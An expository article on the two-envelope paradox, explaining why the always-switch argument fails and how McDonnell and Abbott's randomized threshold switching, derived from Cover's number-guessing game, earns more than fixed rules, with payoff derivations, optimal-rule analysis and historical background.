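# Randomized switching in the two-envelope problem: McDonnell and Abbott's strategy

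## The two-envelope problem and the argument for always switching

The two-envelope problem is a puzzle in probability theory and decision theory. Someone puts money into two identical envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other. A player picks an envelope at random and may then keep it or exchange it for the other one. Nothing in the set-up favours either envelope, yet a short and plausible calculation gives the other envelope an expected value 25 percent above that of the one in hand, whichever one the player picked. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have disagreed for decades about where the calculation goes wrong. In *Randomized switching in the two-envelope problem*, McDonnell and Abbott (2009) proposed a strategy in which the player opens the envelope and switches at random, with a probability that falls as the amount inside rises. This player earns more on average than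 one who always keeps or always switches.

### The rules and the terms

If the smaller amount is x, the envelopes contain x and 2x. The money is in the envelopes before the player picks. The player does not know x and picks each envelope with probability 1/2, whatever the value of x.

In the closed version of the game, the player decides without looking in the envelope. In the opened version, the player looks inside and sees an amount y, which is either x or 2x, before deciding. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, distinguishes these as the problem without and with "peeking". With no amount to base the decision on, a player with a closed envelope can only always keep, always switch, or toss a coin to choose between them. A player who has seen y can let the decision depend on it.

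The expected value of an uncertain payoff is the average of its possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. A fair coin that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $5, and over many tosses the average payoff settles near $5. A conditional expected value is the same kind of average, calculated with the probabilities that hold once some fact, here y, is known. The prior is the probability distribution of x before anyone looks, and it is proper if its probabilities add up to 1. Gill (2021), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, points out that a prior can describe either a host who draws a new x by chance for each game or a player's beliefs about a single unknown sum; the mathematics is the same in both cases.

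### Why switching looks better

Suppose the player opens the envelope and finds $10. The other envelope holds either $5 or $20. The player picked at random, so each possibility seems to have a half chance, and the expected value of the other envelope comes to

(1/2)(5) + (1/2)(20) = 12.50.

That is $2.50 more than the player has. *Winning While Losing* (2009), a news feature on McDonnell and Abbott's work, uses the same example. For any observed amount y, the same calculation gives (1/2)(y/2) + (1/2)(2y) = 5y/4.

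The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Dever explain the argument's appeal by comparing it with a familiar bet. Double or nothing is a fair bet, so double or half must be better than fair. It would be if a player staked $10 on a coin flip that really turned the stake into $20 or $5.

Because the argument works for every y, the player can apply it before opening either envelope and conclude that the other envelope is worth more than the one in hand. After switching, the player can apply it again and switch back. Chalmers, in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, points out that the expected value of each envelope would have to be 1.25 times that of the other, which is impossible if both values are positive and finite. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, gives the envelopes to two players. Each calculates a profit from trading, although whatever one gains the other loses.

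### What the fixed rules actually earn

For a given pair of amounts x and 2x, a player who always keeps the first envelope gets each amount half the time, for an average payoff of (1/2)(x) + (1/2)(2x) = 3x/2. A player who always switches gets 2x when the first pick was x, and x when it was 2x, so the average is also 3x/2. If the gain of a rule is its average payoff minus that of always keeping, then always switching has a gain of zero for every pair, regardless of how the host chose x.

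The $10 calculation combines two different games. A player who switches from $10 to $20 is playing with the pair (10, 20), which has a baseline of $15, while a player who switches from $10 to $5 is playing with (5, 10), which has a baseline of $7.50. Within any single pair, switching is equally likely to win or lose x.

The letter y in "5y/4" is supposed to stand for the amount in hand, but that amount is x if switching doubles it and 2x if switching halves it. This is probably enough to explain the error in the closed version. Ackermans describes the simplest form of the mistake as confusing actual with expected amounts. If the envelopes hold $50 and $100, the expected value of the one in hand is $75, but neither envelope contains $75.

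The paradox is harder to resolve when the player opens the envelope first. In *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, a 1989 column on readers' solutions, Nalebuff reports that the most common reply was a version of the 3x/2 argument, which he did not find entirely convincing. The argument shows that nobody has a reason to trade before looking. But once the player has seen $10, y is fixed at 10 in both terms of the sum, and the player can legitimately calculate the expected value of the other envelope given that amount. If $12.50 is the wrong answer, the error must be in the probabilities assigned to $5 and $20.

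### Half before looking, something else after

Before the envelope is opened, the pick gives the player a one-half chance of holding the smaller amount. The calculation requires the chance of this given that y is 10, which depends on the prior.

Write p(x) for the prior probability of the smaller amount x, and suppose for now that only certain separate amounts are possible. A player can see $10 in two ways. Either the pair is (10, 20) and the pick landed on the smaller amount, or the pair is (5, 10) and it landed on the larger. The pick contributes the same factor of 1/2 to both, so it cancels, and Bayes' rule gives

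probability that y is the smaller amount = p(y) / (p(y) + p(y/2)).

This equals 1/2 only when p(y) = p(y/2), that is, when the pair (10, 20) was as likely as (5, 10) to begin with. If (5, 10) was three times as likely, the chance that the $10 is the smaller amount drops to 1/4, the other envelope is worth (1/4)(20) + (3/4)(5) = $8.75 on average, and the player should keep the $10. Switching and keeping are equally good when that chance is 1/3, since (1/3)(2y) + (2/3)(y/2) = y.

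If x is continuous, the formula needs a correction that several authors missed. Chalmers shows that the odds of holding the smaller amount are 2g(y) to g(y/2), where y is the observed amount and g is the prior's density. The factor of 2 arises because, when y is the larger amount, a narrow band of observed amounts around y corresponds to a band of x half as wide. In an example adapted from his, x is uniformly distributed between $0 and $500. A player who sees $100 is twice as likely to find $200 in the other envelope as $50. A player who sees more than $500 certainly holds the larger amount.

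Only an improper prior can make the chance one half at every y. Such a prior would have to make (5, 10) as likely as (10, 20), (10, 20) as likely as (20, 40), and so on without end. As Norton explains, infinitely many pairs would then have the same probability. Their total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite otherwise, so it could never be 1. Nalebuff mistakenly took this prior to be one that spreads x evenly over all positive amounts. An even spread makes y twice as likely to be the smaller amount as the larger, as in the $100 case. The prior that makes the chance one half gives equal probability to every doubling, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, which, as Gill notes, means spreading the logarithm of x evenly.

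Gill also has a proof that avoids listing the pairs. For any proper prior with a finite mean, the average of y is the mean of x when the player holds the smaller amount and twice that when the player holds the larger. The amount the player sees therefore depends statistically on whether the envelope is the smaller one. Statistical dependence is symmetric, so for at least some values of y, seeing y must change the probability that the envelope is the smaller one. If the mean is infinite, the same reasoning works after applying a function such as the arctangent, which preserves the order of the amounts but keeps them within a bounded range.

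The 5/4 calculation is correct for a related game, in which the chance of double is one half at every y. In this version, which Nalebuff popularized, the host puts a sum in one envelope, hands it to a player named Ali, and then tosses a coin to decide whether a second player, Baba, gets double or half that sum. Whatever Ali finds, Baba's envelope is equally likely to hold double or half as much, so it is worth 5/4 of Ali's on average. In the two-envelope problem, the host fills both envelopes before the player picks one at random.

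### An example with ten amounts

A small proper prior shows how switching can be profitable at nearly every y but yield no profit overall. Let x be equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 dollars. The ten possible pairs have two envelopes each, giving twenty equally likely cases. A player sees $1 in one case, $1,024 in one case, and each of the other amounts in two.

| Observed amount y | Probability | Average change from switching | Probability times change |
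|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/20 | +$1 | +1/20 |
| $2 | 2/20 | +$0.50 | +1/20 |
| $4 | 2/20 | +$1 | +2/20 |
| $8 | 2/20 | +$2 | +4/20 |
| $16 | 2/20 | +$4 | +8/20 |
| $32 | 2/20 | +$8 | +16/20 |
| $64 | 2/20 | +$16 | +32/20 |
| $128 | 2/20 | +$32 | +64/20 |
| $256 | 2/20 | +$64 | +128/20 |
| $512 | 2/20 | +$128 | +256/20 |
| $1,024 | 1/20 | −$512 | −512/20 |

From $2 to $512, the 5/4 calculation is correct because double and half are equally likely, so switching gains a quarter of y on average. At $1 the calculation understates the gain, since the other envelope must hold $2. Switching loses on average only at $1,024, where the loss is always $512. The ten positive entries in the last column add up to 512/20, and the single negative entry cancels them. Always switching and always keeping therefore both average $153.45, which is 3/2 of the mean of x.

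Making the range longer does not make always switching profitable. MathPages' *Two Envelopes* (2014) works through a version with seven amounts, then extends it to about a billion doublings. The player will almost certainly see an amount y below the top, for which the other envelope is worth 5/4 of y on average. The average gain from always switching is still zero, because the rare loss at the top is large enough to cancel the gains at all the other amounts combined. Short ranges are skewed too. Even with ten amounts, a player sees $128 or less three times in four, well under the average of $153.45.

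The table also shows that the observed amount is useful to a player who knows what to compare it with. A player who knew this prior would switch at every amount up to $512 and keep $1,024, gaining an average of 512/20 = $25.60 more than with either fixed rule.

### Where the puzzle came from

The oldest relative of the problem is a puzzle about neckties, which Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, traces to a 1930 French book by the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik. Two men compare their ties, and the owner of the finer one must give it to the other. Each reasons that he stands to win more than he can lose. Kraitchik had a second version with purses of pennies. In 1953 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a puzzle, which he credited to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, about an infinite pack of cards with consecutive numbers on their two sides and ten times as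 many cards at each step up. Littlewood called the pack a "monstrous hypothesis", and it has the same defect as the prior that makes all pairs equally likely. In 1982 the recreational mathematics writer Martin Gardner changed the purses to wallets and admitted that he could find no simple way to say what was wrong with the players' reasoning. The statistician Sandy Zabell introduced the envelopes in 1988 and named the puzzle the exchange paradox. According to Gill, Nalebuff got it from the economist Hal Varian, who got it from Zabell. Nalebuff posed it to his readers that same year, and in his 1989 column he credited Zabell with the first solution, which is that gains and losses cannot be equally likely for every amount the player might see.

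### A player without a prior

Zabell's point refutes the argument for always switching, at least in the form that relies on equal chances. (Some proper priors with an infinite mean favour switching at every y with unequal chances, and they need a separate answer.) Whether the player should keep the $10 still depends on how the host chose the amounts. If the host drew x uniformly from between $0 and $500, the player should switch. MathPages mentions a host who always puts an odd number of dollars in one envelope and twice that number in the other. The $10 is then certainly the larger amount, and the player should keep it.

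Bayes' rule settles both cases once the prior is specified, but the original puzzle does not specify one. No proper prior gives even chances at every y, so knowing nothing about the host does not justify assuming even chances after seeing the $10. The fixed rules earn 3x/2 on average whatever the host does, but they ignore the observed amount. The remaining question is whether a player who has seen y, but has no idea how the host chose x, can use y to average more than 3x/2.

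## How a random threshold beats both fixed rules

The player can beat both fixed rules with a method that comes from a guessing game without money. Cover (1987), an information theorist at Stanford, described the game in half a page in *Pick the Largest Number*. One person writes any two different numbers on separate slips of paper. A second person picks a slip at random, reads the number, and guesses whether it is the larger. Blind guessing is right half the time, and Cover wrote, "It seems absurd that he can do better."

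### Cover's number game

The solution uses a third number. Diamond (2018), in *A Generalized Cover's Problem*, reproduces Cover's own version. The guesser draws a random number T, independently of the slips, and treats it as a stand-in for the hidden number. If T is larger than the number in hand, the guesser says the hidden number is larger. Otherwise, the guesser says the number in hand is larger. T can come from any distribution that gives some probability to every interval, however short, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve).

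Let the two numbers be a and b, with a the smaller. What happens next depends on where T falls.

- If T is below both numbers, the guesser says that the number in hand is larger, whichever slip it is. This is right for b and wrong for a, so the guesser is right half the time.
- If T is above both numbers, the guesser says that the hidden number is larger, whichever slip it is. This is right for a and wrong for b, so again the guesser is right half the time.
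- If T is between them, a guesser who sees a finds T above it and correctly says that the hidden number is larger. A guesser who sees b finds T below it and correctly says that b is larger. The guesser is right every time.

If q is the probability that T falls between a and b, then

chance of being right = (1 − q)(1/2) + q(1) = 1/2 + q/2.

Because T can fall in any interval, q is greater than zero for every pair, and the chance of being right is always above 1/2. The guesser doesn't know in advance whether T has landed in the gap, but doesn't need to, because when T misses the gap, the guesser does no worse than by guessing blindly.

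The advantage can be small. In *Guess the Larger Number*, Gnedin (2016) considers a version with whole numbers from 1 to 10. The guesser draws T uniformly from the whole numbers 2 to 10 and keeps the number in hand if it is at least T. Even for consecutive numbers such as 6 and 7, one of the nine possible values (T = 7) separates them, so the guesser is right with a probability of at least 1/2 + 1/18, or about 56 percent. The writer can prevent the guesser from doing better than this by choosing uniformly among the nine pairs of consecutive numbers. If the numbers have no limit, the writer can bring the guesser's probability as close to 1/2 as desired, but it always stays above 1/2.

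A random threshold gives an advantage even when a bigger number is not more likely to be the larger of the two. Bigger numbers often are, but Gnedin shows that they need not be. Suppose the writer always picks a multiple of 3 and the number after it, such as 3 and 4 or 300 and 301. Then 300 is always the smaller number and 4 is always the larger. Someone who knew this habit could be right every time. A guesser with a random threshold doesn't know it and will sometimes wrongly accept 300, but is still more likely to accept 301 than 300. That difference gives the guesser an advantage on this pair, and the same holds for every other pair.

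The method requires both numbers to be written down before the random pick. Diamond describes a variant in which the writer shows one number and only then decides at random whether the hidden one will be higher or lower. No strategy beats 1/2 in that game, because the guesser sees the same number either way. Ali is in the same position in the coin-toss game with Baba. Switching is still a good bet, but no threshold will help Ali guess whether Baba has double or half.

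### Where the idea came from

The reasoning behind Cover's 1987 game is older than the game itself. Gnedin traces it to the statisticians David Blackwell and Bruce Hill, and Gill finds a "highly disguised" form of the puzzle in a 1951 paper by Blackwell. Hill studied a model in which, whatever number one has observed, the next is equally likely to be higher or lower. He used a comparison with a threshold to show that no ordinary probability distribution has this property. If one did, no rule could guess right more than half the time, but a random threshold lets a guesser do so. The 5/4 calculation depends on the same assumption of even chances.

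The game is also the smallest case of Googol, a 1958 betting game in which a player turns over slips one at a time and tries to stop at the largest number. According to the notes on Cover's page at Fermat's Library, Martin Gardner wrote about Googol in his *Scientific American* column in February 1960 but dismissed the two-slip game as trivial.

Over lunch in 2003, Cover suggested to Derek Abbott of the University of Adelaide that the strategy should also work for the two-envelope problem. "I thought he was nuts and refused to believe it," Abbott recalled in *Winning While Losing*. He came to accept the idea over several years, helped by his background in Brownian ratchets, devices that make randomly moving particles drift in one direction.

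### From a threshold to a switching probability

To use the idea with envelopes, the player draws T, opens an envelope, sees y, and switches if T is larger than y. The probability of switching after seeing y is therefore

P(y) = Pr(T is above y).

This switching function falls as y rises, because T is less likely to exceed a larger amount. McDonnell and Abbott use the name "Cover's strategy" for random switching with a decreasing P(y).

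The player can also skip the threshold and choose the switching probability P(y) directly. For example, P(y) = exp(−y/20) is close to 1 for very small amounts and close to 0 for very large ones. A player who finds $10 could use a random device to switch with probability exp(−10/20) = 0.607. Alternatively, the player could draw T beforehand from an exponential distribution with a mean of $20 and switch if T is above $10, which has the same probability. The player sees only one amount per game, so the two procedures have the same average results. Diamond shows that any random threshold can be rewritten as a probability function, and Gnedin shows the reverse for functions that cover the full range from 0 to 1.

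A function with a narrower range also works, but its advantage is smaller. Suppose P(y) falls from 0.6 for the smallest amounts to 0.4 for the largest. This is equivalent to always switching in 40 percent of games, always keeping in another 40 percent, and using a random threshold in the remaining 20 percent. Only the games with a threshold produce a gain. A result of Gnedin's implies that stretching such a function to run from 1 to 0 improves the player's chances for every pair. In this example, stretching makes the advantage five times as large.

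### The payoff formula

A player in the envelope game cares about money rather than the number of correct guesses. In *Probabilistic reasoning in the two-envelope problem*, Burns (2013) derives the average payoff from the four possible outcomes and credits the analysis to Abbott, Davis and Parrondo's *The two-envelope problem revisited* (2010). The last column of the table gives the probabilities for the pair (10, 20) when P(y) = exp(−y/20), so that P(10) = 0.607 and P(20) = 0.368.

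| Amount observed | Decision | Payoff | Probability | Probability for (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | switch | 2x | (1/2)P(x) | 0.303 |
| x | keep | x | (1/2)(1 − P(x)) | 0.197 |
| 2x | switch | x | (1/2)P(2x) | 0.184 |
| 2x | keep | 2x | (1/2)(1 − P(2x)) | 0.316 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives

average payoff = (1/2)[2xP(x) + x(1 − P(x)) + xP(2x) + 2x(1 − P(2x))]

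= (1/2)[3x + xP(x) − xP(2x)]

= 3x/2 + (x/2)[P(x) − P(2x)].

A random threshold earns an average of (x/2)[P(x) − P(2x)] more than either fixed rule, which averages 3x/2. For the pair (10, 20), the gain is 5 × (0.607 − 0.368) = $1.19, which raises the average payoff from $15 to $16.19. The player gets the $20 in about 62 games out of 100, compared with 50 under either fixed rule.

Cover's number game leads to the same formula. The difference P(x) − P(2x) is the probability that T falls between x and 2x, called q earlier. The player ends up with the larger amount with probability 1/2 + q/2, and that amount is x more than the smaller one, so the gain is xq/2. With the exponential threshold and the pair (10, 20), T falls below $10 in 39 percent of games and above $20 in 37 percent, and the average payoff is $15 in both cases. In the other 24 percent, T falls between the two amounts and the player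 always finishes with $20.

P is 0 at every amount for a player who always keeps, 1 for a player who always switches, and 1/2 for a player who tosses a fair coin. In all three cases P(x) equals P(2x), so the bracketed term in the formula is zero and the average is 3x/2. If P is strictly decreasing, P(x) is greater than P(2x) for every x, so the average is above 3x/2 for every pair. A player who switches more readily from larger amounts averages less than 3x/2.

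This derivation does not use a prior. The amount x is fixed, and the only probabilities come from the player's random pick and random switching. If the host draws x from some distribution, the overall gain is an average of positive numbers, so it is also positive. This holds even if the host knows the player's switching function. A host who wants to limit the gain could then choose pairs that make it tiny, but no pair makes it zero.

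The strategy can raise the average payoff even when some of its switches are mistakes. Suppose the host always pairs an odd number of dollars with its double. A player who sees $10 should then keep it, but with P(y) = exp(−y/20) the player switches 61 percent of the time. The same player switches from $5 more often, 78 percent of the time, which more than makes up for the mistakes. For the pair (5, 10), the average payoff is $7.93, against $7.50 for the fixed rules. A player who knew the host's habit would do much better, but the strategy is meant for a player who knows nothing about the host.

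### What McDonnell and Abbott published

McDonnell and Abbott published their analysis of Cover's strategy, with a smoothly decreasing P(y), in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*. They also ran simulations (20,000, according to *Winning While Losing*) in which the strategy raised the player's payoff. McDonnell, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Scientists Crack Two-Envelope Problem*, compared the strategy with never switching and with switching at random regardless of the amount. Abbott stressed that the player doesn't need to know the distribution of the amounts or the "house limit", the most the host will put in an envelope.

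McDonnell and Abbott then extended the analysis to a fixed threshold rule, which involves no randomness after the first pick. The player chooses a number in advance, switches if y is below it, and otherwise keeps. *Winning While Losing* reports that this rule can also produce a gain over never switching, depending on the pair. With a threshold of $15, a player facing (10, 20) always finishes with the $20. The same player always keeps when facing (20, 40) and always switches when facing (5, 10), so the average in both games is still 3x/2. In general, a fixed threshold gains x/2 if it falls between the two amounts and nothing otherwise. It never does worse than always keeping or always switching, but over many games it does better only if the host sometimes picks a pair with the threshold between its two amounts.

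A random threshold combines many fixed ones. For the pair (10, 20), a threshold between the two amounts gains $5, and the exponential T lands there 24 percent of the time, which gives the average gain of $1.19 found above. The player accepts a smaller gain on that pair than a well-placed fixed threshold would give, in exchange for some gain on every other pair. Someone with a good idea of where the host's amounts lie would not need to make this exchange. McDonnell, Grant and colleagues (2011) recognized this in *Gain from the two-envelope problem via information asymmetry*, where they wrote about the "suboptimality" of randomized switching.

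In their 2009 abstract, McDonnell and Abbott write that they are analysing the problem with Cover's switching strategy "for the first time". This is too strong if it means that nobody had connected the two before. Bruss and Rüschendorf had already discussed the exchange paradox alongside Cover's game in *The Switching Problem and Conditionally Specified Distributions* (2000). Diamond also points to a 2004 paper by Samet, Samet and Schmeidler that puts the two games into a common framework. Neither paper shows that anyone had worked out the player's payoff, but both show that mathematicians knew of the connection.

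A blog post by Yudkowsky (2008), *The Rhythm of Disagreement*, came closer. It discussed a two-envelope algorithm from the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, in which the player opens an envelope and switches with a probability that decreases as the amount inside increases. This is Cover's strategy applied to the envelopes. Yudkowsky added that a player with some prior knowledge could do better with a "derandomized version", although it would lack Thrun's exact guarantee, and a reader suggested a cutoff at the median of the player's own distribution. A later repost, *Seq Rerun The Rhythm of Disagreement*, dates the original to 1 June 2008, so both the random strategy and the fixed threshold rule were in public discussion the year before the journal article.

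Abbott got the idea from Cover in 2003, so there is no reason to think it came from the blog. McDonnell and Abbott may still have been the first to publish a full analysis of the payoff of Cover's strategy in a journal, which is probably the fairest reading of their claim. In the 2010 paper, Abbott and two co-authors reduced the analysis to an elementary argument and described the strategy as a random choice whose bias depends on the observed amount. Burns notes that their result requires only that P(y) fall as y rises, and that choosing the best P(y) would require knowing how the host's amounts are distributed.

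## How large the gain is and which rule is best

A switching function P(y) that falls as y rises gains an average of (x/2)[P(x) − P(2x)] on every pair (x, 2x), but the gain varies widely. For the pair (10, 20), P(y) = exp(−y/20) gains $1.19. For the pair (1000, 2000), it gains less than a trillionth of a cent. How much better a player can do depends on what the player knows about the prior.

### The best rule for a known prior

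Suppose x has a density f and the player knows it. After seeing y, the player faces two possibilities. If y is the smaller amount, switching wins y. If y is the larger amount, switching loses y/2. The odds between these cases are 2f(y) to f(y/2), as explained earlier for continuous priors, so switching pays on average when

2f(y) × y > f(y/2) × y/2, that is, when 4f(y) > f(y/2).

The best rule is to switch at every y that meets this condition and keep at every other y.

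Randomness cannot improve on this rule. At any given y, a player who switches with probability P(y) gains, on average, P(y) times the average profit from switching at that y. The best P(y) is therefore 1 if that profit is positive and 0 if it is negative. A random choice does as well only when the profit is zero.

Take an exponential prior with a mean of 1, so that f(x) = exp(−x) and the fixed rules average 1.5. The condition becomes 4exp(−y) > exp(−y/2), which holds when y is below 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. This threshold falls between the two amounts when x is between 1.39 and 2.77, which happens in 3 games out of 16. The player then gains x/2, and in all other games the average gain is zero. The overall gain is

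(1/2) ∫ x exp(−x) dx, taken from 1.39 to 2.77, which is 0.180.

The best rule's gain is 12 percent of the baseline. A player who could see inside both envelopes and always took the larger amount would gain 0.5, so the best rule achieves only a little over a third of the maximum possible gain.

If the player instead uses P(y) = exp(−my), the gain is (1/2)[1/(1 + m)² − 1/(1 + 2m)²], which reaches its maximum of 0.101 at m = 0.351. At that m, the rule is equivalent to drawing a random threshold with a mean of 2.85, close to the best fixed threshold. But the draws vary widely around that mean, so the player loses 44 percent of the available gain.

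The rule that earns the most money differs from the one that most often ends with the larger envelope. Under the same prior, a threshold of 1.39 gets the larger amount in 62.5 percent of games and a threshold of 2.77 does so in 59.4 percent, but the lower threshold gains less money, only 0.125. Switching risks y/2 to win y, so it can be worthwhile even when it will probably lose.

In their 2011 paper, McDonnell and colleagues compared randomized switching with the optimal rule for a family of generalized exponential distributions. They recommended randomizing only to a player who does not know the distribution, because randomizing can always produce some gain.

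Tyler (2014) argues in *The Two-Envelope Problem* that the player must know how the host fills the envelopes as well as the distribution. If the host draws an amount from the exponential distribution above and puts double that amount in the second envelope, the draw is x and the best threshold is 2.77. If the host instead puts half the amount in the second envelope, the draw is 2x and the best threshold is 1.39. Tyler suggests that a player who doesn't know the distribution could assume one and refine it after each game.

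The best rule isn't always a threshold. Suppose the host uses the pairs (10, 20) and (40, 80) equally often. The player should switch at $10 and $40 and keep at $20 and $80, for an average gain of $12.50. This rule can't be written as a threshold, because the player must keep $20 but give up $40. With the best threshold, anywhere between $40 and $80, the average gain is $10.

### Knowing only the mean and the spread

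A player may know roughly how much money the host uses without knowing the full distribution. Egozcue and Fuentes García (2015), in *An Optimal Threshold Strategy in the Two-Envelope Problem with Partial Information*, worked out what a threshold can guarantee when the player knows only the mean μ and variance σ² of x. They placed a parabola underneath the curve that describes the threshold's gain for each x. The average height of a parabola depends only on the mean and variance, so it gives a minimum gain that holds for every distribution with those two values. The threshold that makes this minimum largest is

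b = √(2(μ² + σ²)), with a guaranteed gain of (3 + 2√2)(3μ/2 − b).

When x has a mean of 8 and a variance of 1, the threshold is 11.40 and the guaranteed gain is 3.49, on a baseline of 12. The actual gain is 3.98 if x has a gamma distribution and 4, the most any player could get, if x has a uniform distribution. The uniform distribution runs only from about 6.3 to 9.7, so a threshold of 11.40 always falls between x and 2x.

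The guarantee requires μ² to be at least 8σ², so the standard deviation can be at most about 35 percent of the mean. If the amounts are more spread out, then for every fixed threshold there is some distribution with the same mean and variance for which the threshold gains nothing. Such a distribution puts some pairs entirely below the threshold and the rest entirely above it. The exponential prior has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so knowing only its mean and variance would not guarantee a gain from any fixed threshold. Egozcue and Fuentes García left the study of Cover's strategy under the same partial information for future work.

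### How small the host can make the gain

A player who knows only that every amount is at least c can still guarantee a fixed sum. With P(y) = c/y, the gain on any pair is

(x/2)(c/x − c/(2x)) = c/4.

A reader commenting on *The Rhythm of Disagreement* proposed this rule for a minimum of $1 and posted a short simulation that let others substitute any distribution. The gain is 25 cents for every pair. With a minimum of $100, the gain is $25.

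No rule guarantees more than c/4. Suppose a rule gained at least g on every pair. Then P(x) − P(2x) would have to be at least 2g/x for every x from c upwards. Apply this to x = c, 2c, 4c and so on, and add up the results. On the left, everything cancels except the first and last values of P, and their difference can't exceed 1 because both are probabilities. On the right, the sum is

(2g/c)(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...),

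which approaches 4g/c. So 4g/c is at most 1, and g is at most c/4.

The table compares this rule, for c = $1, with the exponential function used earlier.

| Pair | Gain with P(y) = exp(−y/20) | Gain with P(y) = 1/y | Gain with 1/y as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | $0.02 | $0.25 | 16.7% |
| (10, 20) | $1.19 | $0.25 | 1.7% |
| (100, 200) | $0.33 | $0.25 | 0.17% |
| (1000, 2000) | almost nothing | $0.25 | 0.017% |

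The guarantee has some value when the amounts are near the minimum and very little when they are far above it. If there is no minimum, the host can also shrink the gain in dollars by using tiny amounts.

A host can also limit how much a player who knows the prior gains. One way is to make each of the ten values of x, from $1 to $512, half as likely as the one before instead of equally likely. A player who sees any amount from $2 to $512 then has a 1/3 chance of holding the smaller amount, so switching and keeping are equally good on average. The observed amount helps only at $1 and $1,024. The best possible rule gains 25.02 cents, compared with 25 cents for P(y) = 1/y, which doesn't require knowing the prior. When the ten values were equally likely, the best rule gained $25.60.

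The chance of ending with the larger envelope has no such minimum. Another comment in the same thread proves this by repeated doubling. If P fell by at least a fixed amount at every doubling, it would eventually go below zero. So for every rule there are pairs on which the chance is as close to 1/2 as the host likes. Gnedin adds that in a repeated guessing game the writer can widen the range of numbers each round. The guesser then has an advantage in every round, but the long-run share of correct guesses approaches 1/2.

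### Why no single random rule is best

One rule dominates another if it does at least as well on every pair and better on at least one. Gnedin identified all the strategies in the guessing game that always beat even chances and are not dominated by any other. As switching probabilities, they are the functions P(y) that decrease strictly from 1 to 0. Each is equivalent to using a random threshold, so a guesser has nothing to gain from looking for a different kind of method.

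The same reasoning applies to the envelopes. Consider a chain of pairs, endless in both directions, in which each pair is double the last. For any function P that falls from 1 to 0, the differences P(x) − P(2x) along the chain add up to 1. A rule that dominated it would need differences at least as large on every pair and larger on some, but no rule's differences can total more than 1. Measuring the gain in dollars multiplies both rules' differences by the same x/2 on each pair, so it doesn't change which rule does better there. Choosing one such function over another means gaining more on some pairs and less on others, and only information about the host can settle which to choose.

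Fixed thresholds are also undominated, although they gain nothing on most pairs. Some stranger strategies are undominated as well, such as one that always ends with the larger number when the pair is a multiple of 3 and the next integer. That strategy does worse than chance on some other pairs, but no other strategy is at least as good on every pair.

Gnedin also explains how a threshold can work against such a writer, whose bigger numbers are not likelier to be the larger of the two. Comparing a number with a threshold gives reliable information about a whole group of numbers, but not about each one. If the number in hand is at least T, the chance that it is the larger is

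1/2 + (1/2) × the probability that the hidden number is below T.

For instance, if the pairs are ($10, $20) and ($40, $80), $40 is always the smaller amount. But the amounts above a threshold of $15 are $20, $40 and $80, all equally likely, and two of them, $20 and $80, are the larger of their pair.

### The argument over Thrun's algorithm

Sebastian Thrun asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether an algorithm could be more likely than not to pick the larger envelope, however the amounts were distributed. Yudkowsky said no. Thrun replied that no deterministic algorithm could, but a randomized one could. Yudkowsky doubted this because of the principle that "you cannot extract work from noise". After thinking about it overnight, he argued that the algorithm depends on prior knowledge after all, since its benefit disappears if P is nearly flat around the actual amounts. He also accepted that the algorithm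 did what Thrun had said, and decided that it had never conflicted with the principle.

Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008) makes the more general claim that adding randomness helps an algorithm only if some step of the original does worse than random. For example, someone standing in a lava pit may benefit from running in a random direction, but would benefit more from running towards the edge. The summary in *Seq Rerun Worse Than Random* adds that anyone who can recognize such a step should be able to design a non-random improvement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how useful randomness is. *The Power of Noise*, a later essay on the debate, largely sides with Aaronson and denies that their disagreement was merely about the meaning of words.

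Both sides are right, at least about the envelopes. Under any given prior, the gain from a random threshold is an average of the gains from the fixed thresholds it could produce. At least one of those fixed thresholds must match or beat the average, so a player with a prior never needs to randomize. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the random rule can still tie for best. It very nearly does when each possible value of the smaller amount is half as likely as the one before.

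However, the fixed thresholds that are good enough depend on the prior, and Thrun had asked for one rule that works for all priors. No fixed threshold does, because a host could use only pairs in which both amounts are above it. The next table shows the gains when x has an exponential distribution with a mean of $1, $10 or $100. The first two rules are the best of their kind for a mean of $1.

| Rule | Mean $1 | Mean $10 | Mean $100 |
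|---|---|---|---|
| Switch below $2.77 | $0.18 | $0.12 | $0.01 |
| P(y) = exp(−0.351y) | $0.10 | $0.17 | $0.03 |
| P(y) = 1/(1 + y) | $0.07 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Best threshold for that mean | $0.18 | $1.80 | $18.04 |

The random rules hold up better when the player has misjudged the amounts, but their gains are small compared with what a well-informed player could earn. Suppose a player thinks the three means are equally likely. That belief is a prior, and the best rule for it is to switch below about $277, which gains $6.01 on average, compared with 16 cents for the function 1/(1 + y). Almost all of the $277 threshold's gain comes when the mean is $100, but a player who holds this belief should accept that.

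The belief may be wrong. If the host knows about the $277 threshold and puts less than that in both envelopes every time, the player always switches and gains nothing. A host who knows the function 1/(1 + y) can't reduce the gain to zero, because the player hasn't yet made the random draw when the host fills the envelopes. So randomness is useful to a player who wants a guarantee or faces an opponent, but unnecessary for one who trusts a prior.

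Some of the disagreement in the comments came from confusing the expected gain in money with the chance of getting the larger envelope. One reader thought the expected benefit must be practically zero for a player who knew nothing, because P can fall only so far over an infinite range of amounts. The 25-cent rule is a counterexample for money, because the drop in P between x and 2x shrinks as fast as the sum at stake grows. The reasoning does hold for the chance of getting the larger envelope. The reader also objected that 25 cents was hardly a large benefit, which is fair if the envelopes hold thousands of dollars.

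### What people do with the envelopes

Most people have no explicit prior or random device, but they might still switch less often as the amount rises. Butler and Nickerson tested this in 2008 with six versions of the problem. According to Burns, they told participants that one envelope held a random amount from $1 to $100 and that a coin toss had decided whether the other held double or half. Participants who could see the amount tended to trade below $50 and keep above it. They did so even in versions where this made no sense, such as when they knew they had the first envelope and should always have traded. Butler and Nickerson concluded that people were using rules of thumb and largely ignoring the structure of the problem.

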